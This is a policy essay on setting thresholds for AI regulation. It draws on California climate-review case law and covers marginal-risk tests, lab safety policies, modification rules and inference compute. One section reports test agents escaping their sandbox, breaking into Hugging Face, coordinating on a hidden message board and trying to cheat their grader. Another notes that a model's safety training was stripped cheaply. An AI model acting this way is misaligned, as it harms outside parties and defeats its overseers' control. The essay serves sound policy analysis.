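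A paper by the state's air pollution officers had suggested a threshold of 900 tonnes, roughly the emissions of 52 homes. The Sacramento committee tested thresholds of 900 and 1,100 tonnes on 74 local projects. The lower one caught 77 percent of the projects and the higher one 73 percent, a difference of three projects, and both covered more than 95 percent of the emissions. The committee chose 1,100 partly because the Bay Area used that figure, and a lower one might have made Sacramento look like a worse place to build. The choice did little harm in this case, but the same reasoning could push thresholds up whenever neighbours compete for business.

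Fixed tonnages also favour small, wasteful projects over large, efficient ones. The California Office of Planning and Research's *CEQA 202 Series* (2023) makes this point by contrasting 12 single-family homes far from the city with 400 affordable, all-electric flats near public transport. An efficiency threshold, such as 4.6 tonnes per resident or employee, corrects for size. The fair-share method goes further by judging a project by whether it does its part to meet an agreed target.

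The Bay Area's 2022 version of the fair share is based on what a new building has to include for California to meet its goal of carbon neutrality by 2045. The building can't have gas appliances or pipes, or waste electricity. It needs charging equipment for electric cars, and housing has to be planned so that residents drive 15 percent less than the existing average. A project can instead comply with a suitable local climate plan. Developers are not responsible for making the state's power stations carbon-free, because the design of a building can't do that.

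The table applies these methods to the two housing projects, with invented emissions and numbers of residents.

| Method | 12 homes, 36 residents, 300 tonnes a year | 400 flats, 800 residents, 1,600 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Zero threshold | Significant | Significant |
| 1,100 tonnes | Not significant | Significant |
| 4.6 tonnes per person | Significant (8.3 tonnes) | Not significant (2 tonnes) |
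| Bay Area fair share | Significant if the homes use gas or residents drive as much as average | Not significant if the flats meet the whole list |

The fixed tonnage and the efficiency threshold give opposite answers for both projects, although nobody disputes the emissions.

### What courts wanted to see

California's courts have mostly let agencies choose among these methods, but they have rejected several thresholds because the agency couldn't show why its number fitted the project.

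The leading case concerned Newhall Ranch, a planned development of up to 20,885 homes near Los Angeles. The development would emit about 269,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, 245 times Sacramento's threshold. California's 2020 target required statewide emissions to be 29 percent below "business as usual", the level forecast without new climate measures. The environmental report found no significant effect because it calculated that Newhall Ranch's emissions would be 31 percent below the business-as-usual forecast for the development itself.

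The California Supreme Court's *Center for Biological Diversity v. Cal. Dept. Fish & Wildlife* (2015) accepted consistency with the state's emissions target as a test of significance. A project that does its fair share helps solve the cumulative problem, and new housing for a growing population will produce some emissions wherever it is built. But the court found no evidence that a 29 percent cut for the whole state meant a 29 percent cut for each new project. New buildings are easier to make efficient than old ones, so new projects may have to make larger cuts than the average.

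In an invented example, new buildings produce 10 percent of the forecast emissions, and everything else can be cut by only 25 percent. New buildings would then have to cut their emissions by 65 percent for the state to reach its 29 percent reduction. The report also hadn't shown that its business-as-usual figure used the same housing density as the state's forecast.

Justice Corrigan objected that the court was not deferring enough to the agency. The majority answered that an agency can choose its method, but if it relies entirely on one number to find no significant effect, it has to research and document that number.

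Later courts applied the same standard. A court struck down San Diego County's greenhouse gas threshold of 4.9 tonnes per resident or employee because the county had not formally adopted it through a public process and had not explained why the statewide data it used suited projects in San Diego (CEQA Developments, *Fourth District Holds San Diego County's Threshold of Significance for Evaluating GHG*, 2018). Sacramento County won a similar case in 2023 because it had used county data to calculate separate thresholds for homes, businesses, industry and transport (Downey Brand, *Court Upholds Master Plan EIR's Climate Change Analysis*). San Diego County lost again, also for lack of evidence, over thresholds that let small and infill projects skip an analysis of vehicle travel (CEQA Developments, *Fourth District Invalidates San Diego County's Infill and Small Project VMT Screening*, 2025).

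A court can also accept a threshold that the regional air district never adopted. The California Court of Appeal's *Upland Community First v. City of Upland* (2024) concerned a warehouse that would emit 5,222 tonnes a year more than the gravel operation it replaced. The city first compared this increase with a threshold of 10,000 tonnes. A local professor objected that the threshold was meant for factories and power plants, and urged the city to use 3,000. The developer added solar panels and vehicle chargers, and a new calculation put the increase at 2,904 tonnes.

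The trial court found too little evidence for either threshold. The appeal court reversed that decision and upheld the 3,000-tonne threshold, which the air district had only proposed, because that threshold was based on a state survey of 711 projects. It did not decide whether a 10,000-tonne threshold would have been acceptable.

About two-thirds of the fall from 5,222 to 2,904 tonnes came from a higher estimate of the gravel operation's existing emissions, not from the solar panels. The court inferred that the first estimate had left out the operation's 78 daily trucks, so the correction was probably fair. But with the first estimate, the increase would have been 4,441 tonnes, which is above the threshold.

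The court also seems to have misread the survey. It treated projects above 3,000 tonnes as the top tenth of all projects, but the Sacramento district describes the South Coast method behind that figure as meant to bring 90 percent of emissions under review. Both could be true only if a tenth of the projects produced nearly all the emissions. In Sacramento's sample, about three-quarters of the projects exceeded the district's own threshold, though it was lower than 3,000 tonnes. The phrase "captures 90 percent" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear what is being measured. An AI threshold that captures 90 percent of large models may capture a very different share of the risk.

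US federal review has moved in the opposite direction since 2025. That year the White House Council on Environmental Quality rescinded its National Environmental Policy Act regulations, which had required agencies to consider cumulative effects. The same year, the US Supreme Court held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that the agency reviewing a proposed 88-mile crude oil railway in Utah did not have to examine the drilling and refining that might follow, because those were separate projects. The Court also told judges to give agencies substantial deference on how far their reviews should extend. California's rules are state law, so they still require the cumulative analysis.

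The federal approach shortens reviews and makes each developer responsible only for its own project. Applied to AI, it would let a company assess its release without considering the versions other people will make from it.

### What carries over to AI

The climate methods depend on three facts about emissions that are not true of catastrophic risk from AI. Emissions from different projects add up, they can all be expressed in one unit, and California has an agreed target for the total.

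Risks from different models often overlap. Suppose ten companies publish models that are equally able to help with a certain attack, and together the models raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Any one of them would have raised it by the same amount. If one company withdrew its model, the risk would stay the same, so each company can correctly claim that its own model adds no risk.

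Risks can also combine. One model might find a flaw in a bank's software while another writes messages that trick an employee into giving an attacker access. If neither model is dangerous alone, removing either one removes the whole risk. Each model's marginal risk then equals the total risk, so the two marginal risks add up to twice the total.

Game theorists divide a joint result using the Shapley value, which is the average of what a participant adds across every order in which the participants could arrive. Each of the ten overlapping models comes first in a tenth of the orders. It adds 1 point in those orders and nothing in the rest, so its share is 0.1 points. If one of the models raised the risk by 2 points, its share would be 1.1, while the other nine would still have 0.1 each. The shares always add up to the total, and the model that raises the risk most gets the largest share.

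It would be hard to use, because somebody would have to estimate the risk from every combination of models. It also doesn't replace the third step of the Californian test. Shares of 0.1 are still below a threshold of 0.5, so a regulator who never looks at the total would clear all ten companies again.

AI risk is probably also spread far less evenly across runs than emissions are across buildings. If 99 runs each add 0.001 points of risk and one adds 2 points, that one run accounts for about 95 percent of the total. A threshold meant to capture 90 percent of the risk would then need to cover only that run. But nobody can estimate a model's risk from the plan for its training run the way an agency can estimate a warehouse's emissions from its building plans.

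The lack of a target is the biggest obstacle to setting a fair share. One could still follow the Bay Area's list of building features and write a list of precautions, such as protecting the weights against theft and testing for dangerous abilities. A developer who took them all would count as having done its part. But someone would have to show that the total risk would be tolerable if every developer did the same. If the precautions cut each developer's risk from 0.1 to 0.02 percent, ten developers would together pose a risk of about 0.2 percent, which is under the 0.5 percent line, but forty would exceed it, at about 0.8 percent.

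The duty to justify a number carries over to AI much better. Under the Newhall Ranch ruling, an agency can't take a figure designed for one purpose and use it for another without evidence that it fits. Legislators have often done this with AI thresholds. The 10²⁶ figure moved from a federal reporting order into two states' safety laws, and California's numbers for catastrophic risk became the condition for stopping a model in Anthropic's draft bill. Either choice might be defensible, but the earlier use of a number isn't enough to justify it.

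The duty to count other people's contributions also carries over to AI, but a developer can't count them alone because it doesn't know its rivals' plans or test results. A public body could estimate the total danger and publish it, much as California's air regulator estimates statewide emissions.

### Marginal risk as a test for releases

Most discussion of this subject in AI has been about marginal risk, or what a single release adds. The best-known framework is by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which concerns models with published weights. Anyone who claims that such a model is dangerous should work through six steps:

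1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Provide evidence of the marginal risk, compared with closed models and older tools such as web search.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For a biological threat, the fourth step means comparing people who use the model with people who have only the internet. Correct answers from a model about a virus don't show that the model adds any danger, because the same answers might be in a library. The randomised trial with novices made this comparison, so its finding of no clear benefit was informative.

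Kapoor and colleagues found that much of the earlier research on misuse had skipped some of these steps. Applying the framework themselves, they found a real marginal risk from open image models, which people use to make sexual images of others without consent. They judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They made that judgment in early 2024, long before models found hundreds of unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, and someone working through the six steps today might reach a different conclusion.

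The main argument for marginal assessment is that it measures what a decision will change. If ten equally capable models are already freely available, blocking an eleventh protects almost nobody and deprives users of its benefits. Marginal assessment is also fairer to newcomers, who would otherwise be held responsible for dangers that older companies created. It can also show that a release makes the world safer, such as when people switch to it from a product with weaker safeguards.

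Under California's guidance on emissions, a developer may subtract the emissions of whatever a project replaces only if there is substantial evidence that those emissions will stop. Similarly, a company that claims its careful AI model will displace a careless one should have to show that users will leave the careless one. Ordinary customers may well switch, but people planning an attack have every reason to stay. The safer model might therefore take most of a rival's business without reducing the rival's contribution to catastrophic misuse.

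Small marginal risks are also hard to measure. A laboratory trial that needs about 6,000 novices per group to detect a 20 percent improvement needs about 23,000 to detect a 10 percent one. A rule that allows each release to be 10 percent more dangerous than the last therefore depends on a difference that no one is likely to measure, and a finding of "no significant increase" may only mean that the study was too small.

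The most serious objection to a marginal test is the one that persuaded the Californian court in 2002. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the test becomes less strict as the situation gets worse. The court struck down an exemption for projects that would leave conditions essentially the same, and developers make almost exactly that argument when they point to similar models on the market. Their version is stronger in one respect, because an extra tonne of pollution always adds something, while an eleventh copy of the same ability might add nothing. But that defence works only if the models are the same, and companies rarely release a model to match existing ones.

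### The Code of Practice and its reference models

The EU's Code of Practice requires less of a developer whose model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. In particular, the developer can skip independent external evaluation of the risk in question. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would increase the risk.

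This avoids the compounding in the ten-release example, because a model that is 10 percent more dangerous doesn't qualify. The reference model must normally have passed a full risk assessment. The developer also has to know a lot about the reference model, so it would naturally choose one of its own earlier models and would find it difficult to use a competitor's closed model.

The weaker part is an exception for models that were on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. They can serve as references without a full assessment under the Code, unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. This spares developers from reassessing old products, but later models could then be compared against a level of risk that nobody has measured.

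### Clauses that depend on competitors

Some companies' policies go further and let the company relax its own safeguards when a rival lacks them. OpenAI's 2025 policy lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

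The last condition prevents two companies from undercutting each other forever, since each would have to stay above the other, but it still lets all the others lower their protections to just above those of the least careful developer. If one company protects its model at a level of 20 on some scale and nine others are at 100, all nine could in principle move to 21. The condition about overall risk is supposed to stop this, but each company would apply it to its own change, and any one of the nine changes may look minor.

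Anthropic's policy had a similar clause from October 2024. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because its own added risk would be small. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems, and to press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped a more important commitment, Anthropic's pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

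The reason for such a clause is that a pause by one company could increase the risk. If a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the careless one may reach a dangerous ability first, with fewer protections and more influence over what happens next.

But suppose two equally advanced companies both reason this way. The chance of catastrophe is 2 percent if both continue, 1.8 percent if only one does, and 0.2 percent if both pause.

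| | Company B continues | Company B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A continues** | 2% | 1.8% |
| **Company A pauses** | 1.8% | 0.2% |

If one company pauses while the other continues, the risk falls by only 0.2 points, below the 0.5 percent line. Each company can therefore conclude that its own decision is insignificant, even though the two decisions together add 1.8 points to the risk. A condition about having a significant lead makes this outcome more likely in a close race, because neither company has such a lead.

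The numbers in this example are invented, and a company might slow down without having committed to it, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next pre-training run. But outsiders can't rely on voluntary restraint that a rival's progress could end. Solving the problem takes an agreement or a law that binds both companies, which Anthropic's chief executive has been asking for. A better estimate of either company's marginal risk wouldn't solve it, because both estimates in the example are already correct.

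### Choosing what to compare with

Many of these difficulties arise because the baseline moves with each release. A fixed baseline avoids the worst of them, because the test doesn't get easier to pass when other companies release dangerous models. OpenAI compares a model's help with biology to that of the tools available in 2021. California's SB 53 doesn't count other foundation models as existing sources of information, so a developer can't excuse the information its model provides by pointing to a competitor's model.

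If each release is 10 percent more dangerous than the last, a moving baseline always shows a 10 percent increase. With a fixed baseline and a threshold of double the original danger, the first seven releases pass and the eighth exceeds the threshold, at 2.14 times the original level. The eighth developer may find this unfair, since it added no more than the others did. A factory that opens in a polluted valley is in the same position, and the Californian court accepted that the threshold for such a factory should be lower.

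A fixed baseline becomes outdated too. Once an ability is widespread and can't be withdrawn, the 2021 baseline will flag every new model that has it, including those that add no danger. For a trigger this is tolerable, because it only leads to an extra assessment, which may find something the model's predecessors couldn't do. For a limit, it could mean withholding useful models without improving safety. A regulator could therefore use the fixed baseline to decide which releases to examine, and consider marginal risk only when deciding whether to hold one back. The developer would then have to provide evidence that its model adds little, and the regulator would have to check how many others had made the same claim.

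## What makes a deployment significant once the model is trained?

A model that summarises patients' notes for a hospital can have the same weights as one that searches the hospital's network for flaws, and therefore the same training compute and the same score on a test of the bare model. The risk differs because of how people deploy the model: who can use it, what it can reach, how many copies run and for how long, how much computation each task gets, which safeguards are on, and whether the developer can withdraw the release.

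### From a chatbot to a thousand agents

Wider access makes it more likely that at least one user has bad intentions. Suppose one person in a million would use a model to attempt a serious attack. If the developer admits 1,000 people at random, the chance that at least one of them would do so is 0.1 percent. With a million users the chance is 63 percent, and with 10 million it is nearly 100 percent. Real attackers look for the model that helps them most rather than arriving at random, so the true chances are probably higher unless the developer vets its users.

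Tools matter because a model with a command line, a password and an internet connection can act by itself, while the same model limited to writing text needs a person to act on what it writes. Toh and Jain propose a scale of autonomy from 0 to 4. At level 0 a system only answers prompts, and at level 2 it carries out plans of several steps with human checkpoints. At level 3 it works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment. A rating of 3 or 4 counts towards placing a system in their strictest tier of access, even if its test scores alone would not. This seems sensible, but the accuracy of the rating depends on how well the operator knows what the system can actually reach.

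The chips that trained a model can also run many copies of it. Meta used 16,384 chips at once to train Llama 3.1 405B. If one copy of a newer model needs eight such chips, that cluster can run 2,048 copies, which work as many hours a week as about 8,600 full-time workers. Rare behaviour also becomes common when a model performs many tasks. If a model does something seriously unacceptable on one task in 10,000, an operator who gives it one task a day will see this once every 27 years on average, while an operator who gives it a million tasks a day will see it about 100 times a day.

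A mistake can last longer when a release can't be undone. Suppose users find a way around a model's safeguards, and this creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per day. If the developer runs the model itself and fixes the problem after 30 days, the total risk is 0.3 percent. If the weights are public and stay useful to attackers for three years, it is about 10 percent. The daily risk might fall as society's defences improve, but the developer can't fix or withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

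### One model, three kinds of release

The table compares typical terms for the same model.

| | Limited preview | Public service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Organisations the developer has vetted | Almost anyone who signs up | Anyone who obtains a copy |
| Tools and networks | Agreed with each organisation | Those the developer offers, plus whatever customers connect | Whatever the user connects |
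| Copies and computation | Capped by agreement | Limited by price and the developer's chips | Limited by the chips the user can buy or rent |
| Safeguards | Sometimes looser, with close monitoring | Refusals, filters and monitoring, which the developer can update | Only those in the weights, which users can remove |
| If something goes wrong | The developer cuts off a few users | The developer can withdraw the model, at some cost to customers | The developer can warn people but can't recall the copies |

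A preview may give a few organisations a more dangerous version of a model than the public ever gets, so it isn't always the least risky kind of release. OpenAI, for example, reserves Astra's advanced hacking abilities for vetted users.

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone access to it, but the number of copies someone can run depends on their budget. At $2 per chip-hour, running ten copies on eight chips each costs $3,840 a day, which a lone attacker can afford. Running 2,000 copies costs $768,000 a day, which is an obstacle for a hacking campaign that needs thousands of agents, though the cost falls as chips improve. Publishing weights also has benefits that a hosted service can't fully match. Toh and Jain oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models, but they list private use on one's own machines, adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research and independent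 audits as benefits.

Only hosted releases can be reversed, so it makes sense to try them first. A preview can reveal problems before a public launch. But a clean record as a public service is weaker evidence of what will happen once the weights are out, because copies of the model won't have the service's filters and monitoring. Before publishing the weights, a developer should test the worst version that a competent outsider could make from them. Marginal risk, meaning how much risk the release adds beyond that of models already available, is a separate question.

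### The break-in at Hugging Face

All three kinds of release assume that the model stays under control until the developer lets others use it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and that the company never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol itself played a smaller part.

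Several deployment factors were unfavourable at once. The safeguards were weaker than in OpenAI's products because evaluators wanted to see what the models could do. The agents gained network access that nobody had granted them. They were supposed to work separately but pooled their discoveries on an improvised message board. The agents that drove the incident used an extremely large amount of reasoning. But no outsider had access to the research model, and OpenAI could quarantine its weights afterwards.

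The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents looked for answers on other companies' systems, and some kept going for days after they had found the answer because they believed the grader would require more. It required only the answer, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

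The trouble started well before the evaluation, on May 12, when an agent left the first note for other agents during a training run. Another agent reached the internet on May 26. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't understand what it meant. They cleaned up the affected system, evaluations resumed, and by July 8 the agents had built a new board. The company's security alert came on July 19, 68 days after the first note and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

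A threshold that applies at public release comes too late for this kind of harm, and it would never have applied to the research model. Training and testing are also uses of a model, and they can be riskier than an ordinary chat service when they involve tools and many copies. This is the best argument for Amodei's proposal that developers assess risks before training and internal use.

The argument that OpenAI needed better safeguards rather than another threshold has some merit. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the guardrails OpenAI uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. Evaluators have to switch off a model's refusals, but they can leave monitoring on. Someone still has to decide which tests need the better safeguards, though, and the number of agents, their tools and their reasoning effort are more useful for that decision than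 a release date.

METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public depends on OpenAI's own account of what happened in training during May and June.

### What the law asks about internal use

California is one of the few places with explicit rules on this. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a large frontier developer's safety framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that, before extensive internal use begins, the company must say why it believes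 its precautions are adequate.

The law doesn't define "extensively". A company could argue that a week of evaluations is not extensive use, even with hundreds of agents running.

The company must separately send summaries of internal risk to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. The office must keep them confidential and restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. Secrecy is reasonable because the summaries may describe security weaknesses, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether they are any good.

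The three months between summaries is also long enough for a whole incident to unfold. In the Hugging Face case, 70 days passed between the first note on the board and OpenAI's public disclosure. A summary can only cover what the company has assessed, and in early July the leaders who dealt with the security problem didn't know the board existed.

Incident reports are due sooner, within 15 days, but the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. The fourth covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. Lawyers could dispute whether a break-out during a hacking test qualifies, since the test was meant to elicit hacking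 but not an attack on another company. The law would be clearer if it also covered any unauthorised access by a model to outside systems, regardless of the damage.

European law is less explicit. Most of the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A model that writes code for a company's commercial service might well qualify, while a research model that only takes tests might not. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) cites a legal analysis that finds only narrow exceptions for internally deployed systems, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail what the duties mean in practice.

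### When does a changed model count as a new one?

An assessment applies to a particular version of a model, but developers and users keep changing models. The European Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as part of the same model's life, so that developer has to keep its risk assessment up to date. If somebody else modifies the model, the Commission's guidelines treat them as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects this only in exceptional cases. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

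Someone who modifies a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of that compute, or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If they don't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Fine-tuning this model with 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore make someone a provider only if they could neither find nor estimate its training compute.

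California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but leaves each large developer to define that term in its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the report, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they don't have to state a definition. Pistillo and colleagues note that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered fine-tuned versions of already covered models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

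The experiment mentioned earlier, which removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200, shows what such numbers miss. Meta trained that model on about 2 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. At $2 per hour, $200 rents an H100 for 100 hours, enough for about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation.

| | FLOP | Share of the original training |
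|---|---|---|
| Original pre-training | 8.4 × 10²³ | 100 percent |
| The Commission's line for modifiers | 2.8 × 10²³ | 33 percent |
| Removing the safety training, at most | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.02 percent |

The modification that removed Llama 2's safeguards was about 2,000 times too small to meet the European threshold, and its cost was 50,000 times below SB 1047's. Llama 2 is an old model that was never especially dangerous. But if a model could help with a pathogen, the same kind of modification would make that help available to everyone it used to refuse. Whoever removed the safeguards would also fall outside California's current law, because their own computation would be far below its threshold.

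An alternative is to measure the change in behaviour. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes this option, which compares the abilities or individual answers of the two versions, alongside proxies such as the computation and data used in fine-tuning. If the original refused 980 of 1,000 dangerous requests and the modified version refused 40, the modified version would be a new model for safety purposes, even if the fine-tuning used little computation or data.

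Nobody can run the behavioural test on every derivative on Hugging Face, and people who strip safeguards on purpose won't volunteer their models for testing. It is therefore most useful for companies that modify and sell models openly, and for the original developer's own updates. There it works best with Google DeepMind's rule of comparing each version with the last fully assessed one.

A model can also become more dangerous without further training, for example when someone connects it to a bank's payment system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that a system can move into a higher risk tier of the Act when someone puts it to a new use. OpenAI's policy of retesting after a major change in how people can use a model follows the same logic. It would be sensible to extend that policy to large changes in tools, reasoning effort or the number of agents.

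### Computation at the moment of use

Inference is the computation a model performs when it is used, and it increases when the model reasons for longer, tries a problem many times or works in a group of agents. Ansari found that the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary arrangements all attach duties to training compute but not to inference.

That finding is a little narrower than it sounds, because the survey didn't include California, and both California and the EU require developers to consider risks from use once a model is covered. The gap is in the criteria for which models are covered. If a company gives an old model a hundred times more computation per task, the increase doesn't count toward any threshold in these laws.

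Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the ratio surely varies by task. But the reasoning models discussed earlier and the role of reasoning effort in the Hugging Face incident are good evidence that using more compute to answer can reduce the training an ability requires.

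A threshold on inference compute could be one way to fill the gap. For example, a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to process each token, and somewhat more for long texts because of attention.

| Invented use | Tokens per task | FLOP per task | FLOP per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million people each get five chat answers a day | 2,000 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10²³ |
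| 1,000 agents each spend a day on one hacking task | 10 million | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²¹ |

A threshold on total computation would flag the chat service, which uses 100 times more, and miss the hackers. Computation per task separates the two cases much better, since it is 5,000 times higher for the agents. But an engineer designing a turbine may also need 10 million tokens, and a hacker can split one task into many small ones. A threshold on computation per task would therefore be a poor limit, though it could be a decent trigger for reviewing the account more closely.

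Ansari reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules at the time of use, and finds that fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium skill, and none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. If the weights are published, users can remove the controls inside the model, though a cloud platform can still keep its own. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement; a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

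One of the more practical ideas is to make cloud companies verify who their customers are, as banks do. Ansari cautions that this is harder for inference than for training, because there are far more requests and reading them invades users' privacy. A rule that covers only heavy users avoids much of that problem. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the thousand agents above cost $100,000 a day. A provider has few customers that large and already bills them, so it could check their identity and ask what they are doing without reading anybody's chats. This wouldn't help with a developer's internal use, where the company would be checking itself, so someone independent would need access to its logs.

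### Which harms grow with the number of users

The AI Act includes reach among its criteria for designating a model and presumes high impact at 10,000 registered business users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, examines what reach can and can't show.

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and they are mainly concerned with bias. If a slanted chatbot changes the opinion of one user in 1,000, it changes 10 minds with 10,000 users and 100,000 with 100 million. The model doesn't have to be especially capable to have this effect. They think that such harms are almost certainly happening already, but that reach alone can't plausibly cause a catastrophe.

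They leave out models in critical services such as power or finance. This matters because if most of a country's banks relied on one model, a single fault could disrupt them all on the same day. The significance of such a deployment depends on the share of the essential service that relies on the model. A chatbot that gives recipes to 50 million users has far greater reach but much less potential for disaster.

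| Harm | How it depends on the number of users |
|---|---|
| Bias and misinformation | Grows roughly in proportion |
| Fraud | Grows with the number of criminals who use the model |
| Failure of a model shared by essential services | Depends on how many services rely on it |
| An engineered pathogen | One capable user is enough |
| Loss of control during training or testing | No outside user is needed |

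In the pathogen case, the number of users still affects the odds that one of them is an attacker, as in the calculation with one attacker in a million. But a developer can't treat a small user base as proof of safety, especially if the users chose the model for its skill in biology.

Counting a model's users is hard because a business that builds an app on the model may appear as one customer of the developer and have a million customers of its own. Röttger and colleagues would have every large provider, including companies that host other developers' models, report monthly how many people use each model through apps and programming interfaces, and the authority would add up the reports for each model. The researchers reject download counts as too weakly related to actual use, and they leave out people who run a model privately for themselves, because those people hardly change totals in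 the millions. That omission is reasonable when the concern is bias, but when the concern is a weapon it excludes the person who matters most, since someone planning an attack has good reason to run a private copy.

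## How should a threshold be chosen when no standard is agreed?

Even people who want an international treaty against dangerous AI training disagree by a factor of a thousand about where a ban should start. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements and finds that only four, all from 2025, name an amount of compute: a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

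| Proposal | Bans runs above | Licenses or monitors runs above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | No number |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |

Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have broken Scher's and Al Ramiah's proposed bans but would only have needed a licence under Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals. The proposals are more alike in structure than in numbers. Scher, Miotti and Aguirre all start oversight at a hundredth of the compute they would ban.

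Disagreements over where to set a threshold can come partly from different beliefs about facts, such as how much compute a dangerous model needs today and how fast that amount is falling. Better tests and forecasts can narrow those differences. The rest of the disagreement is about how much risk to accept and which benefits to give up. Suppose two officials agree that runs of a certain size have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. If one would allow the runs and the other would ban them, no test result will settle their disagreement.

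Whether a threshold can be enforced is also a factual question, and higher thresholds are easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips or more, unless someone is hiding them. A site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container and looks ordinary from outside. At 40 percent utilisation, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, but would need 80 years for 10²⁷. Enforcing a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP therefore depends on tracking almost every chip. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible for new chips, because so few companies can make them, but they estimate that around a million existing chips are unaccounted for. Someone who thinks the risks justify a threshold of 10²⁴ could still choose a higher one because inspectors could enforce it.

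### A rule for placing a trigger

A trigger only starts an assessment, so its placement is mostly a question of when an assessment is worth the money. A simple rule is to assess a case when

p × L × e > c

where p is the chance that the case is dangerous, L the loss if it is, e the share of that loss that an assessment would avert, and c the cost of the assessment.

Suppose an assessment costs $5 million and would prevent 20 percent of the expected harm (e = 0.2). This would be the case if evaluators find a danger half the time, the developer acts on 80 percent of their findings, and its safeguards then prevent half the harm (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5). The threshold probability, p = c / (L × e), is then 2.5 percent for a loss of $1 billion and 0.025 percent for a loss of $100 billion.

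The line therefore rises when developers ignore test results. If they acted on only 8 percent of findings, e would be 0.02 and the line for a $1 billion loss would be 25 percent. Testing achieves little if nobody has to act on the results, so before testing more models, a regulator in that position should seek the power to require safeguards.

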